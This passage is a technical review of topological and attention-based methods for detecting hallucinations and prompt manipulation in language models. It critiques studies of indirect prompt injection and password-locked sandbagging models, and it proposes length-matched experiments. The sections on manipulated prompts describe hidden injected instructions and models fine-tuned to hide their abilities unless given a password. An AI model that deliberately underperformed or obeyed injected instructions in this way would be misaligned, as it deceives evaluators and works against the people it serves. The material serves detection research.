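A newer detector, SinkProbe, drops the subtraction and keeps each head's largest averages, called sink scores. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, compared it with TOHA's divergence and other attention features on four models and seven data sets. The learned methods all used the same type of classifier and the same five-fold cross-validation. For Mistral-Nemo, the largest model with 12 billion parameters, the AUROC values were:

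| Data set | Laplacian eigenvalues | Share of attention (Lookback Lens) | TOHA's divergence | Sink scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.804 | 0.841 | 0.813 | 0.811 |
| HaluEvalQA | 0.831 | 0.837 | 0.837 | 0.849 |
| NQ-Open | 0.765 | 0.782 | 0.776 | 0.787 |
| SQuADv2 | 0.777 | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.790 |
| TriviaQA | 0.860 | 0.866 | 0.865 | 0.878 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.806 | 0.804 | 0.811 | 0.821 |
| UMWP | 0.847 | 0.866 | 0.841 | 0.876 |

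Across all four models, sink scores performed best in 23 of 28 cases and TOHA's divergence in two. TOHA's divergence beat the Laplacian eigenvalues in 20 cases. But the differences are small. Sink scores led TOHA's divergence by about 0.01 on average, and the gap was often smaller than the variation between folds.

These results look very different from those of Bazarova and colleagues, where TOHA's divergence was far ahead on CoQA. TOHA is designed for answers that should follow a given passage, and several of these data sets, such as the mathematics problems in GSM8K and UMWP, don't include one. Every method in the comparison also had a full set of labelled answers, while TOHA's own tests use 100. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against TOHA in its intended setting, but it shows that a simple average of attention weights can match a topological feature elsewhere. HalluZig was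 not in the comparison.

Binkowski and colleagues argue that several earlier detectors implicitly depend on sinks. The algebra supports this for the Laplacian eigenvalues. For TOHA, they point out only that sinks are likely to appear in the spanning tree, which doesn't show that sinks cause its scores. They also say that sink scores correlate with hallucinations but don't establish that sinks cause them.

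Sink scores are less reliable near the end of a text, where the average covers very few rows. The last token's score is its attention weight on itself, so it can look like a sink even though no other token attends to it. This may partly explain why the lower-ranked sinks often appeared in the generated answer.

Detectors based on attention maps should also be compared with signals that don't require them. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* reports an AUROC of 0.757 for the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, pooled over four model families, and 0.63 for answer length alone. The models' stated confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36, so they tended to express more confidence when they were making things up. The paper also compares whole heads topologically, but these results don't use that comparison.

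Entropy also has limits. The same paper finds that the signal reverses for invented citations, which models produce with more confidence than real ones. In the tests by Bazarova and colleagues, a detector based on maximum entropy scored between 0.47 and 0.85 with Qwen2.5-7B alone, depending on the data set.

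## Tests on manipulated prompts

Tsai and colleagues claimed that adding text to a prompt, which can change what a language model does, also alters the loops and voids in its attention maps. They presented the work at a student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. Harvey Mudd College's *Using Topology to Characterize and Interpret Large AI Models* (2026) describes it as a student project for MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Their results support only a difference in loops, much of which could be due to the greater length of the manipulated prompts.

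### Prompts, models and layers

Tsai and colleagues made each manipulated prompt by putting a prefix in front of an ordinary text. For what they call sandbagging, they made 50 pairs of prompts, with and without a prefix, using Yelp reviews and prefixes from *Sandbagging research sprint 1*, a collection on Hugging Face. For code injection, they made 20 pairs by putting hostile instructions or code fragments in front of short Python exercises.

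The paper describes the sandbagging prefixes as adversarially optimised to degrade a model's output, but those listed on the collection's page are short greetings and status messages about training, deployment or normal operation. None contains an instruction to perform badly.

The six models are BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, ELECTRA-small, CodeBERT (which specialises in program code) and DistilGPT2, the only decoder. All are small. RoBERTa and CodeBERT have 125 million parameters each. For each prompt, Tsai and colleagues averaged the heads of a layer, rescaled the weights to run from 0 to 1, averaged the two weights between each pair of tokens (one in each direction) and subtracted the result from 1. They then computed H0, H1 and H2 with Ripser. At least one figure shows a single head instead of an average.

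Most of the results come from layer 6. Tsai and colleagues justify this partly by citing a 2023 paper by Voita, Sennrich and Titov for the claim that attention in middle layers is topologically more complex and more variable. The reference gives pages 1 to 18 of a journal volume, but dblp's contents list for that volume, *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Volume 11* (2023), doesn't include the paper. Pages 1 to 17 belong to a paper on retrieval-augmented generation. The reference is wrong at best, so it can't support the choice of layer.

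They also cite a 2019 study for the claim that BERT's middle layers hold the richest mix of grammar and meaning. That is a reasonable reason to look at those layers, but it doesn't show that manipulation changes attention topology most there. They write that the topological difference is largest in the middle layers but don't show a comparison between layers. DistilGPT2 has six layers, so layer 6 is its last.

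### More loops that form earlier and die sooner

Loops have lower persistence in the sandbagging prompts, so they lie closer to the diagonal of the persistence diagram. Tsai and colleagues report this in all four models whose diagrams they show. In BERT, the loops in these prompts concentrate at births of 0.008 to 0.012 and deaths of 0.012 to 0.016. The mean Betti curve for loops has a higher peak with the prefix, at a threshold of about 0.011 compared with about 0.013 without it.

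Their descriptions of code injection conflict. They write in one place that the loops cluster near the diagonal, and in another that the loops are confined to a smaller region but don't necessarily have low persistence. They also describe the injection loops in CodeBERT both as tightly clustered and as spanning nearly the whole diagram.

They measured the change between normal and manipulated prompts with the bottleneck distance between H1 diagrams:

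| Model | Sandbagging | Code injection |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.0035 ± 0.0009 | 0.0048 ± 0.0012 |
| RoBERTa | 0.0052 ± 0.0011 | 0.0061 ± 0.0014 |
| CodeBERT | – | 0.0092 ± 0.0018 |
| DistilGPT2 | 0.0021 ± 0.0008 | – |

The caption of the original table adds "×10⁻³", which would make every value a thousand times smaller. This factor is probably a mistake, because the text gives the same numbers without it and they fit the scale of the diagrams. The bottleneck distance between two diagrams is at most half the longest persistence in either one, because matching every loop with the diagonal moves no point farther than that. A distance of 0.0035 therefore requires a loop that lasts at least 0.007, which is plausible when births and deaths are around 0.01.

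The table has no baseline, such as the distance between two ordinary reviews. Their diagrams also differ, and if their bottleneck distance is typically 0.0035, the value for BERT is not evidence of an effect of manipulation. A baseline is also missing for CodeBERT's figure of 0.124, a Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups' distributions of loops. Identical distributions would give 0, but two random groups of safe prompts would not give exactly 0. Tsai and colleagues call the differences "statistically demonstrated" but report no significance test on the H1 diagrams.

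They conclude that models with more capacity show larger changes, but CodeBERT and RoBERTa are the same size, and the code-injection distance is 0.0092 in one and 0.0061 in the other. The rescaling also affects the models differently. In a decoder, the weights already run from 0 to 1, so rescaling changes nothing. In BERT, the largest weight in an averaged map can be well below 1. If it is 0.5 and the smallest is near 0, rescaling roughly doubles the weights and the differences between them. This alone could make the distances for BERT larger than those for DistilGPT2.

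### Why loops at 0.01 don't fit the stated distance

If the distance is 1 minus the weight, loops should form far above 0.01. For DistilGPT2, loops at 0.01 are impossible under this formula, because taking the mean in a decoder keeps every distance at 0.5 or more.

In an encoder, rescaling makes small distances possible, but loops there would need a very unusual map. Suppose a four-token loop in BERT forms at 0.012 and dies at 0.016. Its four sides and one diagonal then have rescaled mean weights of at least 0.984. Since no rescaled weight exceeds 1, each direction of these five pairs has at least 0.968. A token at the end of that diagonal therefore has three weights that are each at least 96.8 percent of the largest weight in the map. Its row sums to 1, so the largest weight anywhere in the map is at most

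$$\frac{1}{3 \times 0.968} \approx 0.34.$$

Ten weights would have to lie within about 3 percent of this maximum, and no token's attention weight on the separator or on itself could exceed 0.34. A peak in the Betti curve near 0.01 would require many such loops at once.

The numbers are much easier to explain if the program used the symmetrised weights themselves as distances. In a text of 80 tokens, the average attention weight is about 0.0125. The paper does not rule this out. It first defines the distance as 1 minus the weight, but its later list of steps ends with the symmetrised weights, and the subtraction reappears only in an appendix. Tsai and colleagues write that their code is available, and the line that computes the distances would show which version they used.

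The difference changes what a loop means. If a small weight counts as a small distance, the filtration first joins the pairs of tokens with the weakest attention between them. A loop is then a ring of tokens in which neighbors hardly attend to each other and attention across the ring is stronger. An attention sink would also connect to the other tokens last instead of first, so it would no longer prevent loops.

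### What the prefix does to length

The sandbagging prefixes in the collection are 15 to 95 characters long, so they add roughly 3 to 20 tokens to the baseline prompt, which has no prefix.

If the program used weights as distances, this extra length would produce all the reported changes. If attention were spread evenly, each weight would be 0.0130 in a text of 77 tokens and 0.0110 in a text of 91, so 14 extra tokens would be enough to move a typical weight by the same amount as the reported peak. Real attention is uneven, but its average weight also falls with length.

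Shrinking every weight by the same factor also lowers persistence. With 91 tokens instead of 77, a loop that forms at 0.0100 and dies at 0.0140 would form at 0.0085 and die at 0.0118, and its persistence would fall from 0.0040 to 0.0034. The longer prompt also has more tokens that can form loops, which would tend to raise the peak of the Betti curve. Added text on any subject could have these effects.

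If distance is 1 minus the attention weight, a longer prompt raises most distances, so loops would tend to form later. The earlier peak would then be harder to attribute to length, but the thresholds near 0.01 would remain unexplained. Tsai and colleagues don't report token counts or a baseline with a neutral prefix of the same length, so their results can't separate the effect of manipulation from that of length.

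They also find that some samples give larger bottleneck distances in all models, and conclude that certain manipulative prompts are universally more effective. But if the models received the same texts, longer prefixes would give the same pattern.

The code-injection baseline is closer to a length-matched control, but the hostile prefixes include program code with many brackets, semicolons and quotation marks. BERT's heads often attend strongly to punctuation, so a harmless line of code could change the diagram similarly.

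### No measured sandbagging and no results for voids

Sandbagging usually means underperforming on purpose, but Tsai and colleagues use the word for any drop in performance that a prefix causes. They didn't measure performance, and their table of model outputs is labelled "Illustrative (not actual)". Five of the six models are encoders, which don't write answers, and the sixth, DistilGPT2, continues text but wasn't trained to follow instructions. The study therefore compares attention on texts with and without certain prefixes, and it can't show how attention changes when a model underperforms.

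In *AI Sandbagging*, by contrast, van der Weij and colleagues fine-tuned models to hide specific abilities unless the prompt contained a password. The models also hid these abilities on tests that were not part of the fine-tuning, such as WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. A researcher can compare a model's scores with and without the password, so there is a measured drop in performance to explain.

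The gap in the evidence is larger for voids (H2). The abstract names them among the features that manipulation alters, but no figure or number in the paper shows a change in them. The method includes computing H2, but the diagrams, densities, Betti curves and bottleneck distances are all for H1, and the 14 changed correlations with linguistic features concern H0. Since voids require such an unusual pattern of attention, it would be useful to know how many of these maps contain any.

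Tsai and colleagues studied only small models and two types of attack. They chose small models because the computation needed for homology rises quickly with prompt length, and they leave open whether the findings hold for larger ones. They also note that manipulation may act on parts of the model that attention maps don't cover, such as the feed-forward layers between the attention layers, and they recommend extending the method to hidden states.

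### Clouds of hidden states

Fay and colleagues studied hidden states in a much larger experiment, published at ICLR in 2026. They used six instruction-following models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters: two versions of Phi-3, two of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Mixtral-8x7B.

In their first attack, indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a document that the model receives with the user's request. The data set has more than 62,000 examples with normal or poisoned documents. For the second attack, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to hide knowledge unless the prompt contains a password, following the method of van der Weij and colleagues. They call the model "locked" without the password and "elicited" with it.

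Each point represents a whole prompt rather than a token. For the injection attack, Fay and colleagues drew 64 batches of normal prompts and 64 of poisoned prompts at each layer, with 4,096 prompts in each batch, and computed H0 and H1 for each. Every diagram is computed from the same number of points, so a longer prompt doesn't add points as it does in an attention map.

They summarised each diagram by 41 numbers, removed the strongly correlated ones and trained a logistic regression on the rest. It labelled every test batch correctly in all six models. Batch size makes this result less impressive, because averaging over thousands of prompts makes even small average differences between conditions easy to detect. The test batches must also share many prompts with the training batches, since the 64 batches in each condition contain 262,144 draws and an average prompt occurs in at least four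 of them.

Topology isn't needed to detect poisoned prompts. In Mistral 7B, linear discriminant analysis, a standard linear classifier, separated the hidden states of single normal and poisoned prompts with an accuracy of 0.995 at layer 1 and 1.000 at layers 8, 16, 24 and 32. Fay and colleagues acknowledge that linear methods work well and use topology mainly to describe how the two sets of hidden states differ.

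### Fewer loops that form later and last longer

Fay and colleagues call the difference topological compression. The term refers to the variety of structures, which is smaller in a poisoned batch even though the points are farther apart. Because of this spacing, the components merge later. There are also fewer loops, and they form at larger distances and last longer. A normal batch has more small loops, with more even persistences.

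The table shows the average difference for Mistral 7B, calculated as poisoned minus normal for injection and locked minus elicited for sandbagging:

| Layer | Injection: birth | Injection: persistence | Injection: number of loops | Sandbagging: birth | Sandbagging: persistence | Sandbagging: number of loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0004 | 0.0000 | −3.8 | +0.0053 | +0.0002 | −27.2 |
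| 8 | +0.0293 | +0.0002 | −118.9 | +0.1925 | +0.0064 | −14.1 |
| 16 | +0.2375 | +0.0047 | −154.8 | −0.0393 | +0.0041 | −10.9 |
| 24 | +0.5694 | +0.0120 | −154.0 | −0.6722 | −0.0315 | +0.2 |
| 32 | +14.74 | +0.3182 | −166.4 | −14.65 | −0.6503 | −9.3 |

For injection, the pattern is clear from layer 8 onwards. For sandbagging, the differences in births and persistence are reversed in layers 24 and 32, where the locked model's loops form earlier and die sooner. This weakens the claim that both attacks share a signature. In Llama 3 8B, however, the locked model's loops form later and are fewer in every layer listed.

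The results for injection also have exceptions. Phi-3-mini has about 136 more loops in poisoned batches at layer 32. In Llama 3 70B, injection raises the number of loops in some layers and lowers it in others. In Mixtral, the loops last longer in poisoned batches up to layer 24 but not at layer 32.

Scale may explain part of the pattern. If every distance in a cloud grows by 10 percent, births, deaths and persistences also grow by 10 percent. The number of loops stays the same, so the loss of about 155 loops in the middle layers of Mistral needs another explanation. One possible explanation is that the hidden instructions, which come from a limited set of safety and security benchmarks, make the poisoned prompts resemble one another in new ways.

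In a second analysis, Fay and colleagues computed a diagram for each prompt in which each point represents a neuron, with the neuron's activations in two successive layers as coordinates. In early layers, the loops of normal prompts have more total persistence, a measure of topological complexity, than those of poisoned prompts. Total persistence then falls with depth for normal prompts and rises for poisoned ones, so it is higher for poisoned prompts in deep layers. The two diverge clearly around layer 12 in Mistral 7B. Shuffling the neurons removes the effect, which suggests that it depends on how individual neurons change between layers.

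Fay and colleagues also grouped the poisoned prompts by whether the model carried out the hidden instruction, refused it or ignored it. In the middle layers, hidden states were more dispersed than normal when the model carried out or ignored the instruction, and less dispersed when it refused. The measure of dispersion isn't topological, but the comparison links a change in geometry to the model's behaviour, which Tsai and colleagues could not do.

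### One name for opposite changes

Tsai and colleagues write that their results fit the topological compression that Fay and colleagues found. The direction of the changes is the opposite:

| | Tsai and colleagues, sandbagging prefixes | Fay and colleagues, injection |
|---|---|---|
| Points in a diagram | Tokens of one prompt | 4,096 prompts |
| Number of loops | Higher peak | Usually lower |
| Births | Earlier | Later |
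| Persistence | Shorter | Longer |

Tsai and colleagues identify compression by lower persistence, tighter clustering in the diagram and an earlier peak in the Betti curve. They also describe it as a loss of complexity that leaves a sparser structure, but their Betti curve has more loops at its peak. A reader of only the two abstracts could easily conclude that the studies confirm each other.

They don't contradict each other either, because loops among tokens and loops among prompts can change in opposite directions. Fay and colleagues also computed only H0 and H1, so neither paper has a result supporting the claim about voids.

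### A length-matched experiment

A model with a password offers the best test, because changing a few tokens changes its performance and leaves the length the same. A researcher could choose two passwords, a and b, with the same number of tokens, and fine-tune two copies of an open model. Copy A shows its full ability only with password a, and copy B only with password b. Both copies then receive the same test questions with each password:

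| | Prompt with password a | Prompt with password b |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A | full performance | sandbagging |
| Copy B | sandbagging | full performance |

Each password is correct for one copy and wrong for the other. The difference between passwords a and b should go in the same direction in both copies if the loops depend only on the password's wording, and in opposite directions if they depend on sandbagging. Test scores must first show that each copy does worse with the wrong password. Repeating the test with several pairs of passwords would show whether the result depends on one particular string.

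The researcher should compute a diagram for every head, using 1 minus the larger weight as the distance, without rescaling. The main measure, chosen before looking at the data, could be total persistence, calculated separately for H1 and H2. Questions of 64 tokens, including the password, would keep the H2 computation manageable, with 635,376 possible tetrahedra per map. Many heads will have a strong sink and therefore no voids, so the experiment's report should state how many heads have voids.

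To test significance, the researcher can swap the two labels within each question and correct for the number of heads and dimensions. If total persistence reverses between the copies, the average weight on the sink may reverse too. The loops therefore add information only if a classifier that uses both measures does better on new questions and new passwords than one that uses only the sink weight.

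To test prefixes like those of Tsai and colleagues, each prompt needs three versions of equal length:

- **Manipulative:** the original prefix.
- **Neutral:** an unrelated sentence with the same number of tokens. Several such sentences would show how much diagrams vary without manipulation.
- **Scrambled:** the tokens of the manipulative prefix in random order, which keeps its vocabulary and punctuation.

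If manipulative prefixes differ from neutral ones no more than neutral ones differ from each other, length explains the published result. If manipulative prefixes differ from neutral ones but not from scrambled ones, the vocabulary is the more likely cause. If they differ from both, and the difference is larger for the prompts on which the model's score drops, the claim about H1 would gain support. The claim about H2 has to be tested separately in the same way, because a change in loops doesn't imply a change in voids.

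## From a topological difference to a claim about the model

A difference between two sets of persistence diagrams can support claims of very different strength. It may describe a head's attention map, help to predict a label, show what the head does, or show that the model's answer depends on the pattern. Each claim needs evidence that the others don't:

| Claim | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
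| Description | This head's map has a loop from 0.6 to 0.9 | A stated construction, and shuffled maps for comparison |
| Prediction | Loops help to identify hallucinated answers | Accuracy on new texts, and simpler features for comparison |
| Function | This head links verbs to their objects | The tokens involved, and a rule that also holds in new sentences |
| Cause | The answer changes if the loop disappears | An intervention on the map |

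The classifiers for grammar, machine-written text, vulnerable code and hallucinations test whether topological features predict a label. Cherniavskii and colleagues go further and present topology as a way to identify heads with linguistic functions. Their evidence is that certain heads' diagrams separate acceptable from unacceptable sentences. This is still prediction, and it doesn't show that those heads have a linguistic function, because an ungrammatical word could disturb a head's attention whatever that head normally does.

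In studies of manipulated prompts, researchers do intervene, by changing the prompt. This tests whether the prompt affects the attention map, but not whether the map affects the model's answer.

Perez and Reinauer took 89 snippets of film reviews that BERT classified correctly until an automated attack replaced some of the words. The topological classifier, which received only diagrams of BERT's attention maps, gave the same answer before and after the attack for 46 of them. Perez and Reinauer count this as robustness. It also means that the classifier's answer can differ from BERT's even though it uses BERT's maps, so the features that determine its answers need not be the ones that determine BERT's.

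Removing an attention head can show that it matters without showing what it computes. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) ranks types of causal evidence and places an intervention effect below a mechanistic role.

### Do attention weights explain outputs?

The best-known objection applies to attention weights in general, and therefore to anything computed from them. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. These models use a single row of attention weights to average their hidden states before making a prediction. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, words with large weights should also rank as important by other measures, and very different weights should change the prediction.

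They first compared the weights with gradients, which measure how strongly a small change to each word would affect the prediction. The average rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the data set. They then shuffled each text's weights 100 times, which often barely changed the prediction. Finally, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the prediction within a small margin, and often found them. In one negative film review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" with practically no effect on the prediction. An exception was finding diabetes in hospital records, where changing the attention did change the prediction for patients with the disease.

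Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They ran four tests of their own:

- They fixed all weights to be equal. On two sets of news texts, the F1 score fell by less than 0.01, so the models hardly needed attention there. On the diabetes task, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
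- They retrained the models from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. For patients without diabetes they varied a lot, which makes the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising.
- They gave the original weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905, compared with 0.863 with equal weights.
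- They trained complete models to make the same predictions with different attention. One matched the original's F1 score on film reviews with clearly different weights, but its weights were a poor guide for the simpler model, which scored only 0.700 with them.

Alternative weights therefore exist for some tasks, but the learned weights contain information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can provide an explanation without being the only one. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that attempts to train models with alternative weights for question answering and inference between sentences did not produce clearly different weights.

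Neither side's experiments carry over directly to persistent homology, because a single row of attention weights has no loops among its tokens, and a transformer has many heads whose outputs pass through further layers. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) concludes that attention is a partial explanation once interventions have tested it.

Recent studies that removed attention heads have had mixed results. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studies a transformer that makes predictions from tables. Two heads in its first layer have equally concentrated attention, with an entropy of 0.22, but only one has a large effect when removed. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) studies a model of gene activity. Removing up to 50 of the heads whose attention best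 matched known gene regulation caused no significant loss, while removing random heads did.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) is more encouraging. In 180 small transformers, it identified two kinds of head by their attention patterns and then replaced the patterns with uniform attention. This made models with one kind of head follow a nesting rule less often and models with the other kind follow it more often. Attention patterns can help find heads that affect a model's behavior, but only an intervention can confirm that they do.

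### Different maps with the same output

A head's output for a token is a weighted average of the value vectors. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that if a text has more tokens than the value vectors have dimensions, many sets of attention weights can give the same output.

The four-token ring from the section on distances shows what this does to a diagram. Each token gives 0.6 of its attention to the next token, 0.2 to the previous one, 0.1 to the opposite one and 0.1 to itself. Suppose the value vectors are

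$$v_1=(1,0),\quad v_2=(0,1),\quad v_3=(-1,0),\quad v_4=(0,-1).$$

Opposite tokens cancel, so adding 0.15 to the weights of tokens 1 and 3 in a row, and taking 0.15 from those of tokens 2 and 4, leaves the average unchanged. Doing this in rows 1 and 3, and the reverse in rows 2 and 4, gives

$$A'=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.45&0.25&0.05\\0.05&0.25&0.45&0.25\\0.25&0.05&0.25&0.45\\0.45&0.25&0.05&0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

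Every row is positive and sums to 1. The output for token 1 is (0, 0.4) with either map:

- **Original:** 0.1·v₁ + 0.6·v₂ + 0.1·v₃ + 0.2·v₄ = (0.1 − 0.1, 0.6 − 0.2)
- **Changed:** 0.25·v₁ + 0.45·v₂ + 0.25·v₃ + 0.05·v₄ = (0.25 − 0.25, 0.45 − 0.05)

The outputs for the other three tokens also stay the same, so every later layer receives the same input and the model gives the same answer, but the diagrams differ. If we use the mean of the two weights in each pair, the original map has a loop from 0.6 to 0.9, and the changed map has no loop because every distance is 0.75. If we use the maximum, both maps have a loop, but it shrinks from (0.4, 0.9) in the original to (0.55, 0.75) in the changed map.

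For n tokens and value vectors of dimension d, each row of the attention map can change in at least n − d − 1 independent directions without changing the output. Since d is 64 in BERT, the bound guarantees such a direction only for texts of at least 66 tokens. The sentences in AlMarri's English grammar data have at most 47 tokens, so this objection does little to weaken the results on them. The 128-token texts that Kushnareva and colleagues used in their work on detecting machine-written text have at least 63 such directions per row. In Llama-3.1-8B, where d is 128, the last row for a 10,000-token prompt has at least 9,871.

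Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that this overstates the freedom, because a head must also be able to produce the alternative map from its queries and keys, and their length limits which maps are possible. In the ring example, a head with queries and keys of length 2 could produce neither map, but one with length 3 could produce both. Bhardwaj and colleagues find that attention weights are more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues suggested, though still not unique.

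Brunner and colleagues' remedy is effective attention, which removes the part of each row that has no influence on the output. In the ring, both maps have the same effective attention: 0.2 to the next token, −0.2 to the previous one, and 0 to the opposite token and the token itself. The two weights between each pair of tokens then average to 0, so the loop disappears. In this example, the output depends only on the direction of attention around the ring, and averaging the two weights removes that direction.

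Effective attention can be negative, as it is here. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version that remains a probability distribution. Persistent homology still works with negative weights, because they only produce distances above 1. Researchers could therefore compute diagrams from effective attention and check whether their classifiers still work. If accuracy fell sharply, the classifiers would have been relying on a part of the map that doesn't affect the model's output.

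Brunner and colleagues found that effective attention resembles ordinary attention less as texts get longer. They also found that BERT's strong attention to the separator in the middle layers disappears from effective attention. The star around the separator, prominent in some heads' diagrams, may therefore contribute little to what those heads output in longer texts.

### Weights without value vectors

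A large weight on a short value vector can contribute less than a small weight on a long one. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore measures the length of the weighted vector,

$$\lVert \alpha\, f(x) \rVert,$$

where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the value vector after the head's output transformation.

Suppose a token gives 0.8 of its attention to a sink whose transformed vector has length 0.1, and 0.1 to a word whose transformed vector has length 2. The sink then contributes a vector of length 0.08, and the word contributes one of length 0.2. The attention map would show a star around the sink, with no loops. A map of the contributions could have a different shape, possibly with loops.

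The attention-map studies described so far use the weights alone. Replacing each weight with the length of its contribution would be a simple check. These lengths don't sum to 1 across a row, and a single length can exceed 1, so researchers would have to choose a scale. The limits on when loops and voids can form would also no longer hold.

The length of a head's output isn't enough either, because a long vector may point in a direction that doesn't affect the answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) takes the dot product of each head's output with the difference between two possible answers' unembedding vectors, which the model uses to score the next token. A vector at right angles to that difference scores 0, however long it is. This score is only a way to rank heads, since a head can also affect the answer through later layers.

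### Which tokens the diagram has lost

Renumbering the tokens of a map does not change its diagram. AlMarri notes that the summaries of H0 keep the distances at which components merge but not the tokens at the ends of those links. In a 12-token sentence, there are 495 ways to choose four tokens and three ways to arrange each choice in a ring, so the same four-token loop could lie on any of 1,485 rings. A ring that connects a verb with its subject, object and adverb has the same diagram as one that connects two articles, a comma and the full stop, if the weights are the same.

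To support a claim about function, a researcher therefore needs to examine the tokens. For many sentences, the researcher could record the two tokens joined by the edge that closes the loop and count how often a parser finds a particular grammatical relation between them. The researcher should also count that relation among random pairs the same number of words apart, because neighbouring words are often related anyway. The relation should then predict which edge closes the loop in new sentences, and no loop should form in sentences where the relation is absent.

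In a deep layer, a token's hidden state contains information from other words as well as the word at that position. Brunner and colleagues found that one can usually recover the original token from BERT's hidden states, but that this becomes harder in later layers. A loop among four positions in the last layer is therefore weaker evidence about the four words at those positions than the same loop in the first layer.

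### Testing the heads

Whether topology can find heads that matter is an empirical question. A test could work like this:

1. Choose a task on which the model's performance can clearly fall, and measure the log-probability it gives to the correct answer.
2. On one set of texts, pick the five heads whose loops have the highest total persistence. Pick further groups of five by simple statistics, such as row entropy, largest weight or weight on the sink.
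3. On a second set of texts, remove each group of heads from the model and measure how much the log-probability falls.
4. Do the same with many random groups of five, drawn from the same layers as the topological group.
5. Repeat the removals on an unrelated task.

Huang ran most of this procedure on GPT-2 small, without topology. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of four words. Huang used half of the 200 examples to pick the five most important heads, judged by the effect of removing each one, and the other half to test them. On the test half, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, which reduces its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random groups of either kind had as large an average drop as the selected five.

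The unrelated task, arithmetic, helps identify heads whose removal damages the model in general. In Huang's first run, removing the selected heads affected copying more than arithmetic, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.078), and it was weaker in a larger run (p = 0.274). The heads clearly matter for copying, but there is no good evidence that their role is specific to it.

Accuracy would have been a poor measure in both tasks. GPT-2 got 99.5 percent of the copying examples right, so a head could make it much less confident without changing its answers. It got none of the arithmetic right, so accuracy couldn't fall.

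A program can also easily remove the wrong thing. A layer joins its heads' outputs and multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them, so to remove one head, a program must set that head's output to zero before the multiplication. Huang found existing code that set values to zero afterwards, which deletes part of every head's contribution. The two methods' results were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

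Setting a head's output to zero puts the model in a state that did not occur in training, which may cause some of the damage. A gentler method replaces the output with its average over many texts. Replacing the head's attention map with uniform attention tests the role of topology more directly, because it keeps the value vectors and removes only the attention pattern.

Heads can also be redundant, so removing them one at a time may understate their importance. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) removes the top k heads together, for every k up to half of the heads, and compares them with five random selections of the same size. Five selections give only a rough idea of how much random groups vary. Huang could use 1,000 because they reused the measured effects of single heads, whereas removing heads together requires running the model again for each group.

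Patching, a complement to removal, replaces a head's output on one prompt with its output on a contrasting prompt, or with its average output over many such prompts. If a model hallucinates on one question and answers a similar one correctly, patching a few heads might restore the correct answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* cautions that such a recovery is an effect within the full model and doesn't prove that the patched heads are sufficient by themselves.

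Comparing topology with simple statistics shows whether topology has helped. If the heads with long-lived loops matter more than random heads but no more than the heads with low entropy, entropy would have been enough, and it takes less computation. If the two groups overlap, only the heads that are in one group but not the other can show whether topology adds anything.

### Changing the loop and keeping the entropy

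A causal claim about a loop in a head's attention map requires changing the loop itself. Removing the whole head also removes everything else it does, and the head might matter because of a single strong link rather than the loop.

Shuffling the weights within a row keeps its entropy and its largest weight exactly the same, but it can create or destroy loops. In the ring, two different swaps give these results, using the mean for the distances and the value vectors from the earlier example:

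| Map | Weight to next, opposite and previous token | Loop | Change in each token's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.6 to 0.9 | – |
| Next and opposite swapped | 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 | none | 0.71 |
| Next and previous swapped | 0.2, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.80 |

All three maps have the same row entropy, largest weight and weight of each token on itself, and each token receives the same total attention. Yet the swap that keeps the loop changes the head's output more than the swap that destroys it. A test that only destroyed loops would therefore prove little if the model's answer got worse, since moving attention to other tokens can make the answer worse whether or not it destroys a loop.

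A better test would make many random shuffles for each head, using the row shuffle that leaves the weights on the sink and on the token itself in place. For each shuffle, the researcher would record how far the head's output moved and how the diagram and the log-probability of the correct answer changed. The researcher would then compare shuffles that move the output equally far and change the H0 deaths equally. H0 has to be matched because the swap that destroys the loop in the table also changes the H0 deaths. If the matched shuffles that remove loops lower the log-probability more than those that keep them, the loops have some importance of their own.

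One reason to expect a small effect is that a head computes each token's output using only that token's row of the attention map. A loop depends on several rows together, so no step in the head uses the loop as a whole. The loop could matter only if later layers combine the outputs of those tokens in a way that depends on all of the loop's links.

### What researchers have tried

No published study appears to have removed heads selected by the topology of their attention maps and compared the damage with that from removing random heads. Nor does any study appear to have changed the loops in an attention map while holding entropy and the largest weight fixed.

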